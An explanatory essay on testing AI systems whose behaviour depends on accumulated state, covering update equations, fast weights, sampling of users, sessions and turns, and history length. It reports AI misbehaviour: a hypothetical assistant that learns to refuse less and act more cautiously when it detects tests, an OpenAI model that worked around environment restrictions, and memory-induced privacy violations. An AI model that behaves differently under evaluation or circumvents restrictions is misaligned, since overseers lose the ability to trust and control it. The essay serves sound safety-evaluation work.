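# Choosing interaction histories for testing AI systems that change with use

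## Systems whose behaviour depends on past use

Some AI systems answer the same question differently depending on what has happened to them since release. Examples include a chatbot that keeps notes about its users, a coding agent on the second day of a long task, and an experimental model that changes some of its own parameters as it processes text. Developers and outside evaluators mostly test systems as released, which doesn't show how these systems behave after a week or a year of use. To test that, they must first choose an interaction history to run the system through.

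The *state* of such a system is everything it retains from past interactions that can affect its next output, such as the text of the current conversation, stored memories and changed weights (the numerical parameters that training sets). A *history* is the ordered sequence of inputs, outputs and feedback that produced a state. The *fresh state* is the state at release, before any interaction. A *probe* is an input that an evaluator gives a system in a chosen state to measure its behaviour. Suppose an evaluator asks an assistant ordinary bookkeeping questions for forty turns and then asks it to help forge an invoice. The forty turns are the history and the forgery request is the probe. The evaluator wants to know whether the assistant refuses as often as it would have on the first turn.

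### How past use enters behaviour

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), describe these systems with an update mechanism and an output distribution. They number sessions and turns separately. With a single clock t, the description comes to two lines:

z(t+1) = U(z(t), x(t), y(t), r(t))

y(t) ~ p(· | z(t), x(t))

z is the state, x the input, y the output and r the feedback, such as a user's rating or an error message from a tool. U is the update rule, which may only append the latest exchange to the conversation. The second line gives a probability distribution because a language model's output is partly random. In a frozen system, U leaves z at its fresh value z(0), so the output depends only on the input.

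The output y appears in U, so a system's replies affect its later state. They also affect its later inputs. A user who gets a poor answer rephrases the question, and an agent's choice of which file to open determines what it reads next. Two models that serve the same users will therefore accumulate different histories, which is a problem for any test that reuses histories from an older model.

### Context, store and parameters

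Pacchiardi and colleagues classify systems by where their state is stored. The simplest place is the context, the text that a model takes as input during one session, which grows with each turn and is lost when the session ends. Other systems add an external store that outlasts the session, such as a chatbot's memory feature, files that an agent edits, or a document index from which the system retrieves passages. The weights of these systems stay fixed, and new behaviour comes from the stored text that the system retrieves. In the third kind of system, use changes the weights themselves, and the change lasts from one session to the next. The classification excludes new versions from the developer and one-off retraining that a user orders, since neither follows automatically from experience.

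By this standard, a model with fixed weights is no longer frozen once a conversation reaches its second turn. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of network layer in the same form, as an initial state, an update rule and an output rule. In self-attention, the mechanism by which most language models draw on earlier text, the state is a list, and the update rule adds an entry for every token (a word or fragment of one). In a recurrent network, the state is a fixed-size vector, and each token changes it slightly. In the paper's own design, the state is the set of weights of a small model, and the update is a training step. A long context and a changed set of weights differ in how much they compress the past, but either can be z in the equations above.

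*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead separates memory inside the model (weights, latent states, cached attention entries) from memory outside it (text records, searchable indices). This distinction also matters to testers because a person can read an external record, while the influence of internal memory shows up mainly in behaviour.

Context normally belongs to one user. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that stores and parameter changes may be separate for each user or shared by all users. If a store is shared, one user's conversations can alter the state that another user encounters, so the relevant history is all users' interactions in the order they occurred.

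### Fast weights, with numbers

Parameters that a model itself updates while it processes input go by the name of *fast weights*. Ordinary training sets the slow weights, which then hold still. The layers of Sun and colleagues update their fast weights W on each input x by

W(t) = W(t−1) − η ∇ℓ(W(t−1); x(t))

where ℓ is a loss that measures how badly the small model predicts part of its input, ∇ℓ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. The layer then computes its output with the new weights. This is gradient descent, the standard method of training, except that it runs during use.

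The smallest useful case is a linear memory, a matrix M that should return a value v when it receives a key k. Its prediction is Mk, its loss is the squared distance between Mk and v, and one step gives

M(t) = M(t−1) − η (M(t−1)k − v) kᵀ

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula, the "delta rule", from the squared loss, with a factor of 2 absorbed into η. In a small example, keys have two components and values have one, so M is a pair of numbers. M starts at (0, 0), η is 0.5, and after every step we read out the value for the key (1, 0).

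| Step | Key | Value to store | Prediction before the step | Memory after the step | Answer to the probe (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fresh | – | – | – | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (0.75, 0) | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | 0.45 | (0.315, −0.58) | 0.315 |

In step 3 the prediction misses by 0.45 − (−1) = 1.45. Half of that, times the key, is (0.435, 0.58), and the rule subtracts this from (0.75, 0). The third pair has a different key from the probe, but it cuts the answer to the probe by more than half because the two keys overlap. If the third pair comes first instead, the memory ends at (0.675, −0.4) and the answer is 0.675. The same three inputs in a different order leave a different state, so a history has to be an ordered sequence and not a list of topics.

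Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, build on this rule. Their memory is a small neural network, and its update has two more parts:

M(t) = (1 − α) M(t−1) + S(t)

S(t) = β S(t−1) − η ∇ℓ

The gate α, between 0 and 1, makes old content fade. With α = 0.2 and no other change, the 0.75 in the table would drop to 0.6 in one step. S is a running total of recent corrections, so a surprising input keeps influencing the memory for some time. Two copies of the system with identical M but different S would diverge at the next input, so S is also part of the state.

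Larger parts of a model can learn in the same way. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, with attention restricted to a window of about 8,000 tokens. One set of layers in the last quarter of its blocks keeps training on incoming text, taking one step about every thousand tokens. When the model writes a long answer, it also trains on that answer as soon as the new text fills a batch, so the output y is literally an input to the update U.

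Some systems change their weights during use but do not keep the changes. In the design of Sun and colleagues, the weights reset for every new sequence. Behrouz and colleagues class test-time training as a form of in-context learning, whose gains disappear with the context. Such a state is parametric because it is stored in the weights, but it lasts only as long as the context. It therefore falls short of Pacchiardi and colleagues' third level, which requires persistence across sessions.

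*Nested Learning* introduces Hope, a model whose memory blocks update at different frequencies. A block that updates every C steps keeps its initial weights throughout any history shorter than C steps. A tester of such a model has to find out where each component stores its state and how long that state lasts.

### What is in use in late 2026

In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote that context and memory features were already in wide use, and that changes to weights after deployment were a subject of research. In January 2026, Fazl Barez had written in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, and that he thought it was fairly far off. Barez also co-authored the Pacchiardi paper, so the two judgements are not independent.

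*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (June 2026) presents a way of training language models on their own prompts as a new method. *VisionHOPE* (September 2026) applies the self-modifying part of Hope to image models, where the unconstrained update is unstable and needs a control on its step size. *Decision Titan* (October 2026) tries a Titans-style memory on maze tasks.

The language models in this line of work are small by commercial standards. Sun and colleagues used models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the Titans experiments used models with 170 to 760 million, and Tandon and colleagues used models with 3 billion. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original Titans paper came without code and left several design choices under-specified, which made its results difficult to reproduce.

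A product could still update its weights without an announcement, and Barez notes that providers disclose little about when their models change. The safest reading is that testers now face state held in context and stores, and that lasting weight changes are a future possibility for which the evidence comes from small research models.

### The failure rate a test should estimate

Let f(z, x) be the probability that a system in state z fails on input x, by whatever criterion the evaluator has set. Let d(z, x) be the share of deployed turns on which a system in state z receives input x. The quantity of interest is then the failure rate averaged over the states and inputs that occur in deployment:

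R = Σ d(z, x) f(z, x)

A test from the fresh state estimates something else:

R₀ = Σ q(x) f(z(0), x)

where q(x) is the share of input x in the test set. Write d(x) for the share of input x in deployment across all states. The gap between the two rates splits into two parts:

R − R₀ = Σ d(z, x) [f(z, x) − f(z(0), x)] + Σ [d(x) − q(x)] f(z(0), x)

The first sum is the effect of state. No choice of questions removes it, because the test puts every question to a system with no past use. It is zero for a frozen system, so testers could ignore it. The second sum is the familiar problem of unrepresentative test questions, and better questions shrink it.

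An example with invented figures shows how much the failure rate in deployment can differ from the rate measured in a fresh state. Suppose 70% of turns occur close to the fresh state, with 1 failure per 1,000 turns. Another 25% occur after moderate use, with 3 per 1,000, and the last 5% after very long use, with 40 per 1,000. The deployed rate is 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.45 per 1,000, and more than half of all failures come from the 5% of turns with the longest past. Testing only the fresh state would give 1 per 1,000, and using a million probes would make that figure more precise without correcting the error. The shares themselves depend on whether one counts users or turns. Fresh-state testing could also overestimate the failure rate, since an assistant that has stored a user's allergies may give safer advice in its hundredth session than in its first.

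The formula needs the joint distribution of states and inputs, since people with long histories are likely to ask different things from newcomers. R is also limited as a target, because two systems with the same R may differ a good deal if one spreads its failures evenly and the other concentrates them on a few users whose assistants have gone badly wrong. And because R describes actual use, it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could steer a system into a bad state. The questions that Pacchiardi and colleagues say an evaluation should answer include how likely typical use is to end in an undesirable condition and how much effort an adversary would need to cause one.

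When z is context, f does vary with it. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work in which current models lose accuracy over long contexts, and other work in which several turns of conversation weaken their refusals. For stores and lasting weight changes, they call the same failures plausible and argue largely by analogy with cases where deliberate retraining on a narrow task changed unrelated behaviour. They regard a full test after every update as ideal but infeasible for a system that adapts often and separately to each user. They therefore propose running systems through prolonged artificial use in a sandbox, which requires sampling histories.

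### Evaluations that expire

According to Barez, developers of today's language models train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it, in that order. The evaluation stays valid until the next version because people use the same model that was tested. If the model learns from its users, it keeps changing after the test, so the evaluation has what Barez calls a half-life, meaning that it becomes less valid over time.

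Barez illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. It passes its safety tests and goes into service. Over six months it learns exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. Other users, most of them in good faith, object to refusals, and because the model learns from user satisfaction, it comes to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise formal tests and become more cautious during them. None of these changes requires an attacker. Barez also argues that safety training in particular is likely to be damaged, because neural networks tend to overwrite old learning with new, and what the model learned in safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else. Continuous testing would not simply solve the problem, because the model would learn from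 the tests as well.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the half-life is a figure of speech that nobody has quantified. How fast R moves away from R₀ depends on the update rule and the traffic. A design might also slow the decay. Barez suggests separating stable components from ones that learn, and Tandon and colleagues have built something similar. Each block that trains during use also contains a second, static layer, which they describe as safe storage for what the model learned in pre-training. They added this layer to guard against forgetting in general, and that does not show that refusals survive.

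Barez excludes memory features and document retrieval from his argument. He notes that looking up a stored note leaves a system's weights unchanged, and that someone can delete the note if it does harm. Harmful patterns in weights, he says, cannot yet be removed reliably. The small memory in the table illustrates the difficulty. If the first of its three entries turns out to be harmful, subtracting the change it made, (0.5, 0), from the final memory gives −0.185 as the answer to the probe. Rerunning the history without that entry gives 0.11. The answers differ because later updates depended on the first one, so subtracting its change does not remove all of its influence.

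The distinction between memory and weights matters for repair, although deleting a bad note does not always remove its effects, because the agent may have written further notes based on it. The distinction matters much less for testing. A stored note that changes the answer to a probe makes the fresh-state result just as unrepresentative as a changed weight does, so the broader classification of Pacchiardi and colleagues is more useful for testing.

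### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture of Erdős in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction in their environment, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round it. In some runs, each step looked acceptable, but the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model.

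OpenAI does not attribute the failures to any lasting change in the weights, and some may not be effects of state at all, because a longer run gives more chances for a failure. If each step of a task carried a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of an unwanted action, a run of 5,000 steps would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one. But OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training for this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer, which suggests that state played a part. A short test misses the failures under either explanation. OpenAI gives no rates, so an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

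OpenAI concludes that evaluations should reflect the distribution and length of runs in real deployment. It built new evaluations from the failures it had observed, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can pause it. To check the monitor, staff replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The replays did not always lead to the same misbehaviour, which OpenAI attributes to randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environments. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and has reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

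## Which users, sessions and turns to sample

OpenAI's conclusion that evaluations should match real deployment leaves open what an evaluator should count. Most people who try an assistant may exchange only a few messages with it, while most of its replies go to people who have sent it thousands. The typical user would then have an assistant in a nearly fresh state, even though the typical reply would come from one in a heavily used state. Pacchiardi and colleagues' question about "typical input sequences" therefore has no definite answer until the evaluator chooses a population and a sampling unit. The *population* is the set of accounts, products and dates that the test should represent. The *sampling unit* is what the evaluator draws at random from it, such as a user, a session, a turn or a moment in time.

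### Testing by expected use

Software engineers have long drawn test cases in proportion to how often people will use each function. The reliability engineer John Musa (1999) called a list of a system's operations, with the probability of each, an *operational profile*. In his example, a telephone system called Fone Follower, fax calls have a probability of 0.15, so a test of 1,000 operations would include about 150 of them. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* defines an operation as a major task that hands control back to the system when it finishes, which is close to a turn with an assistant. Because the profile counts operations rather than users, a customer who makes a hundred calls counts a hundred times.

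A background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes the population for a software test as all possible scenarios of use, each at its true frequency. A scenario is a sequence of inputs, but a list of separate probabilities for individual inputs leaves out their order. Whittaker and Thomason (1994), in *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing*, objected to such lists because earlier inputs change what a user is likely to do next.

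Whittaker and Thomason's example is a menu with five items, three of which do nothing until the user has defined a project. The model tracks the cursor's position and whether a project exists, which makes ten states, plus a few for the start, the end and the other screens. Arrows lead from each state to the possible next ones, each with a probability. Testers calculate these probabilities from how often users made each move in an earlier version of the program. If they have no logs, they give all arrows out of a state the same probability. A random walk from start to end is one test case. The model is a *Markov chain*, meaning that the next step depends only on the current state. Testers can use it to calculate the size of a test before running it. The average case in the example has 20.1 inputs, with a standard deviation of 15.8, and Whittaker and Thomason estimate that 12 cases will cover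 every state and 36 every arrow.

An assistant's state may include the full text of a year's conversations, so a tester can't list every possible state as they could for a menu. A usage chain for an assistant would instead have to describe the user's situation, such as the topic and the stage of a task. The chain would supply the inputs, and running them would produce the assistant's state.

### One service, several failure rates

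Suppose a service has 10,000 users in three groups. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Users | Turns per user | Total turns | Share of turns | Failures per turn | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 9,000 | 10 | 90,000 | 12% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 |
| Regular | 900 | 200 | 180,000 | 23% | 1 in 10,000 | 18 |
| Heavy | 100 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 65% | 1 in 1,000 | 500 |

Heavy users are 1% of users and send about 65% of turns. The average over users gives each person the same weight:

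0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.8 failures per 100,000 turns

The average over turns divides all expected failures by all turns:

518.9 / 770,000 ≈ 67 failures per 100,000 turns

Both figures are correct, and they differ by a factor of 24. The rate R defined earlier is an average over turns, because d(z, x) is a share of deployed turns.

A provider needs the turn average to predict how many bad replies it will send next month. The user average describes what a typical user experiences. Neither gives the number of people harmed. If failures occur independently, nearly every heavy user will see at least one, as will about 18 regular users and one light user. That is roughly 118 people, or 1.2% of all users.

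Sessions are the natural unit when people give the system whole tasks and care whether each one ends well. If sessions average 5 turns for light users, 10 for regular users and 50 for heavy users, there are 46,000 sessions, and weighting them equally gives yet another failure rate, 26 per 100,000 turns.

An evaluator can also take a snapshot of every account's state on a chosen date. This suits a developer who is about to replace the model behind an assistant with stored memories, since the candidate model will inherit those states at launch. An account that has been inactive for months counts as much as a busy one in this sample, unless the evaluator weights accounts by expected use.

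In the example, each group's failure rate is constant. In a system with state, a heavy user's first ten turns might go as well as a light user's, with most failures coming later.

### Length bias

Drawing turns at random favours people with long histories. The average user in the example has 77 turns, but the average turn belongs to a user with many more:

(9,000 × 10² + 900 × 200² + 100 × 5,000²) / 770,000 ≈ 3,295

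A randomly chosen turn also follows about 1,650 earlier turns on average. This is appropriate for estimating R, but treating the result as a statement about users or sessions is an error called *length bias*.

Sampling from the sessions open at a given moment also over-represents long sessions. If one-minute and sixty-minute sessions start equally often, about 98% of the sessions open at any moment are sixty-minute ones.

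Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its sample from the company's developer interface over-represents deployments that need many tool calls (single actions such as running code or editing a file), such as long programming jobs. Anthropic sampled individual calls because it could not reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent into sessions. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding product, but turns there also vary in length. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand ran for over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A sample of turns counts such a turn only once, although it runs for as long as 60 median turns.

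Sampling can also underrepresent messages from long conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations and then one message from each. A message in a 100-message conversation was therefore a hundredth as likely to be chosen as the message in a single-message conversation. They weighted the results to match each day's total volume. As described, those weights correct for differences in volume between days but not for the underrepresentation of long conversations.

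### How unevenly people use assistants

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, drew two samples from the same logs of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, covering April to September 2024. To represent the service's traffic, they sampled about 1,000 conversations a day, 175,061 in all. To represent its users, they sampled about 250 people at each level of activity, from one active day up to 50 or more, and kept all 812,650 of their conversations. A plain random sample of users would have contained few of the most active people, because far fewer people used the service on many days than on a few.

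More active users held more conversations per day, sent more messages in each and wrote longer sentences. Programming made up 5.1% of conversations among people active on 1 to 10 days and 8.9% among those active on 26 or more. The more active users had used the assistant differently from early on. Over the period, the complexity of an individual's messages rose by only 6 to 10%, and the differences between activity levels were about ten times as large as the changes within a person. A tester therefore can't build a heavy user's history by extending a light user's to the same number of turns, because the added turns would have the wrong content.

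Public logs can misrepresent the heaviest users. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) compiled *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT in exchange for transcripts, and the dataset identifies people only by scrambled network addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson tried to remove shared networks from a later edition by dropping addresses with many countries, states or languages, or with more than 161 conversations. That removed 3,099 addresses (fewer than 2 in 1,000) and 677,000 conversations (about a fifth of the total). Some of these addresses were probably offices or automated scripts, but the same rule would also remove a very heavy individual user. The remaining users still resembled Copilot's most active users more than its casual ones.

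Exclusions also determine which population a sample represents. The main ChatGPT sample in Chatterji and colleagues' study omits people who opted out of model training, self-declared minors, logged-out users, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions are reasonable for studying ordinary use, but a safety test that copied them would lose the banned accounts, where misuse is probably most common. Weighting the remaining data could not replace them.

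### Tenure and the calendar

Whether people change as they gain experience is less clear. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's earlier cohorts (groups of people who joined in the same period) send more messages per active user, and that use has grown within every cohort. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, which they attribute mainly to changes within cohorts. Hicke and Tomlinson instead attribute the trends in Copilot's traffic to new users with different habits. The two studies cover different products and dates, and a cohort can change even if nobody in it changes what they ask for. For example, if its casual users start sending more messages and its professional users leave, the share of its messages that are about work falls. The Copilot data are better evidence of how one user's history develops because they follow individuals,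 though they are two years old.

Anthropic (2026), in the *Learning curves* edition of its Economic Index, compared newer and older accounts during one week in February 2026. Personal conversations made up 38% of use among people who had joined a year earlier and 44% among the newest users. People who had joined at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 4 points after adjustment for task, model, country and similar factors. Anthropic points out that people who gave up on the product are missing from the older group. An assistant that has gone badly wrong may lose its user, so some of the worst states may come at the end of short histories, and a sample of long-term users would miss them.

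Users also give a system different feedback as they gain experience. In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that rises to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A test history for an experienced user should therefore contain fewer approvals and more mid-task corrections.

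The date of the sample also matters, because the mix of states and questions in one convenient week may not match the mix in other weeks. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude conversations in November 2025 to 12% in the February week, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. In Copilot, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days of the six-month period to 49.2% in the last ten.

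### Drawing more heavy users and weighting them back

Suppose a service with a million users has the same mix as the example. A random draw of 1,000 users would include about 10 heavy ones, too few to learn much about the group that produces 96% of the failures. *Stratified sampling* splits the population into groups, or strata, and draws a chosen number at random from each. Here the evaluator draws 400 light, 300 regular and 300 heavy users.

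The raw average over this sample would be about 33 failures per 100,000 turns, which is not the average for any real population. To correct it, the evaluator multiplies each case's result by its *importance weight*, which is the case's probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test sample. For light users, the weight is 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25. If the evaluator takes one turn from each sampled user, the same sample can also estimate the turn average, using each group's share of turns as the numerator of the weight.

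| Group | Share of sample | Share of users | Weight for the user average | Share of turns | Weight for the turn average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 0.117 | 0.29 |
| Regular | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.234 | 0.78 |
| Heavy | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 2.16 |

Applying the two sets of weights to the true failure rates gives 2.8 and 67 per 100,000. A heavy user counts 65 times as much in one calculation as in the other, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing the unit.

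The accuracy of the weights depends on the accuracy of the population shares used to calculate them, and before release those shares come from an earlier product or a guess. If heavy users turn out to be 2% of the population, with correspondingly fewer light users, the true average across users is 3.8 and the weighted estimate is a quarter too low.

Stratification alone also yields very few failures. Sampling one turn from each of the 300 heavy users would produce 0.3 failures on average, so the evaluator needs many more turns or a method designed for rare events.

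### Many turns from few users

The cheapest way to get more turns is to take many from each user, but turns from the same user resemble each other. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two turns by one user, and let m be the number of turns taken from each. The variance of the overall average is then larger than it would be for independent turns by a factor that survey statisticians call the *design effect*:

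design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Each turn shares some information with the other m − 1 turns from the same user. Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent, equally weighted turns that would give the same precision. With 100 users, 50 turns each and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the effective size of the 5,000-turn sample is about 463. More turns from these users would add little, because the effective size cannot exceed 100 / 0.2 = 500. Taking 5 turns from each of 1,000 users also gives 5,000 turns, but with an effective size of about 2,780.

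One source of ρ is habit. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed the opening prompts of 139,535 *WildChat* sessions from 7,955 users. People settled into their own ways of phrasing requests within a few sessions and kept them across different tasks. The 2,032 long-term users, about a quarter of the total, supplied 42% of the sessions.

Habits of this kind are a problem for usage chains that start afresh with every session. Suppose half of all users only ask about code and the other half only about cooking. A chain estimated from their pooled logs would generate a code session half the time, so it would produce ten code sessions in a row about once in 1,000 tries, although half of the real users have that history. Using separate chains for separate kinds of user would avoid this.

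The other source of ρ is the state itself, because one bad memory can spoil many later replies. If one user in 1,000 has an assistant that fails on a fifth of its turns, and nobody else sees a failure, ρ is almost exactly 0.2. A test with 100 users and 50 turns each has a 90% chance of including no affected user, and so finding no failures. One turn from each of 5,000 users would catch at least one failure about 63% of the time.

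Spreading the sample this widely is easy with logs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues keep the start of a logged conversation and have the new model write only the next reply, so they can test a late turn without rerunning the earlier ones. An evaluator who has to run each history from the fresh state must run 5,000 turns to reach the last turn of one heavy user. Probing that user's state several times then takes little extra computation, so the best m is higher.

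The design effect formula treats users as independent, but they are not if they share a memory store or weights that change with use. A thousand users of one deployment may then provide little more evidence than a single history. Independent evidence would require several separate copies of the whole deployment, each with its own users. All the usage data above come from products whose weights change only when the developer updates them, and apparently no one has published an attempt to apply this kind of sampling to a model that updates its own weights.

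## How long a history must run before the test

If a system's state has lost the first 4,000 turns of a heavy user's history by turn 5,000, running only the last 1,000 turns would produce nearly the same state. This shortcut works only if the state loses old content fast enough, and some states never lose it.

### Memories that fade

The simplest fading memory multiplies its contents at each step by a constant γ (gamma), slightly below 1, and then adds the new input. An input's weight after n steps is γⁿ, which falls to 1% after 459 steps if γ is 0.99 and after about 46,000 steps if γ is 0.9999. A step may be a token or a whole session, so 459 steps could mean a page of text or more than a year of daily sessions.

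If two copies of such a memory start from different states and receive the same inputs, the difference between them also shrinks by the factor γ at each step. A tester can therefore start from any convenient state, run enough steps of realistic use to make the difference negligible, and then test the system.

The gate α in the Titans memory described earlier corresponds to γ = 1 − α. The plain delta rule has no gate, so it changes an entry only when a later key overlaps with that entry's key. In the worked example, the memory returns 0.75 after two steps, and a million further inputs with the key (0, 1) would not change that answer.

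Even a memory with a low γ may retain old information. Thornton, Shey and Su (2026), in *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration*, trained a small recurrent network called FRANK to report the last digit of a running sum, which depends on every digit since the start. FRANK's recurrent units carry over at most 99% of their previous value at each step, so by the formula a digit should be almost gone after 500 steps. Yet six of ten trained copies were still fully accurate after two million steps. The network also feeds its old state through learned weights into the new one, so it can rewrite the total before it fades. An assistant that copies its old summary into each new summary could preserve an early mistake in the same way.

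### States that keep growing

A store that only adds notes has no γ. A note from the first week may go unused for a year until a question on the same topic retrieves it. Lasting weight changes also add up, and nothing pulls the weights back towards a particular value unless the designer includes something like a gate. Such a state may never settle, in which case no history is long enough to represent all longer ones.

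*PAR* (2026) gives a small example of this kind of drift. Its networks apply one update repeatedly to track how a series of swaps rearranges five items, and they are trained on at most 16 updates. Networks with nothing to hold the size of their state steady worked only up to about 1.8 times the training depth, which the paper attributes to drift. Networks whose state size was held steady, and which were also trained on the correct arrangement after every swap, stayed almost perfect at 256 updates. These updates happen within one computation rather than over months of use, but an error that builds up over repeated updates could make a deployed system fail in the same way.

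### States that training did not reach

A growing state is a problem if the model only works well in states like those in its training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied this in language models with a fixed-size state, such as Mamba-2. The official Mamba-2 models were trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, each starting from a state of all zeros. Several became much worse at predicting the next token once a text ran past that length. In one model, the spread of the values in the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048.

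Their explanation is the *unexplored states hypothesis*. Training on short passages from a zero state exposes a model to only some of the states that long texts produce. With enough training, the model overfits to those states and performs poorly in the others. To test this, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained the models for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of the original training, and changed only how the state began. They tried four methods on models with 370 million, 780 million and 1.3 billion parameters:

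| Starting state during the extra training | Effect on texts far beyond 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|
| Random noise of a fixed size | Slight improvement in the smallest model, none in the others |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Large improvement in the two smaller models, none in the largest |
| Final state of an unrelated passage | All three models worked at 32,000 tokens |
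| Final state of the previous part of the same text | All three models worked at 32,000 tokens |

With 500 steps, the unrelated-passage method extended the usable length to 128,000 tokens. The models needed realistic starting states in training, not long texts. The noise results suggest that making up a state is a risky way to avoid a long run. Independent random numbers with the right mean and variance did not resemble the largest model's real states closely enough, probably because the values in a real state depend on one another.

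Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also introduced *Effective Remembrance*, a measure that could help a tester choose a length. It compares a model's next-token probabilities after the full text with its probabilities after only the most recent part. The result is 0 if the earlier text makes no difference and 1 if it changes the prediction completely. A tester could compare answers after a full history with answers after only the last 100 or 1,000 turns, and use the shortest history for which the difference is negligible. But the measure is an average, so it could be close to 0 even if one probe in a thousand depends entirely on an old note.

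Later work supports the observation but casts doubt on the explanation. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found that longer training also makes transformers worse on texts beyond the training length, although transformers have no fixed-size recurrent state. They describe the problem as overfitting to a length. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced it in transformers and Mamba-2. A 3-billion-parameter transformer trained with dropout on 4,000-token texts could find a planted fact in texts 64 times as long.

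*Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Jiang, 2026) attributes the problem to the learning signal that travels back from later errors to earlier states. Keeping this signal's strength stable improved recurrent models at up to 128 times their training length, without giving them new starting states. These results suggest that unfamiliar starting states are only part of the cause. They do not refute the hypothesis, since a better-trained update rule may also keep the model in states like those seen in training. All three accounts give a tester the same reason to find out how long the training sequences were and to test well beyond that length.

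### Agents with growing memories

These experiments measured predictions and simple tasks. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how safety changes as an assistant's memory fills with ordinary material. They first ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated faster as the crisis approached, even for an assistant without memory, because the emails themselves had become more sensitive. Simply counting failures over time would therefore have overstated the effect of memory.

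The main experiment used histories from Enron mailboxes and two synthetic workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, with about 4,000 interactions each. For each of eight memory designs, the researchers stopped every 200 interactions and gave the assistant the same 40 probes in read-only mode, so that the probes did not enter the memory. They also ran every probe without memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the assistant had retrieved. In one example, a summary of two colleagues' severance payments led the assistant to promise a third employee a specific sum.

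In the synthetic workplaces, the memory-induced violation rate rose to about 0.3–0.5 for memory designs that search widely through old material. It stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2, for a short-term memory that returns only recent items. Rates were lower on the Enron mail, but the trend was the same. These results are consistent with the broad memories accumulating material while the short-term memory forgets it.

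The violation rates are less reliable than their upward trend. Most results come from probes the researchers selected because at least one design had failed on them in a pilot run, so the rates do not estimate how often violations occur in deployment. A random set of probes showed the same rise at lower rates. The judge, a language model, also raised many false alarms. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' human check, the annotator agreed with only 81 of 161 memory-induced labels.

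The researchers argue that these errors raise the whole curve equally and so cannot create a trend. But in their counts, the judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe replies without memory (4.5%) and 112 of 678 with it (16.5%), which leaves some doubt. If the error rate also grows as the store fills, part of the rise could come from the judge.

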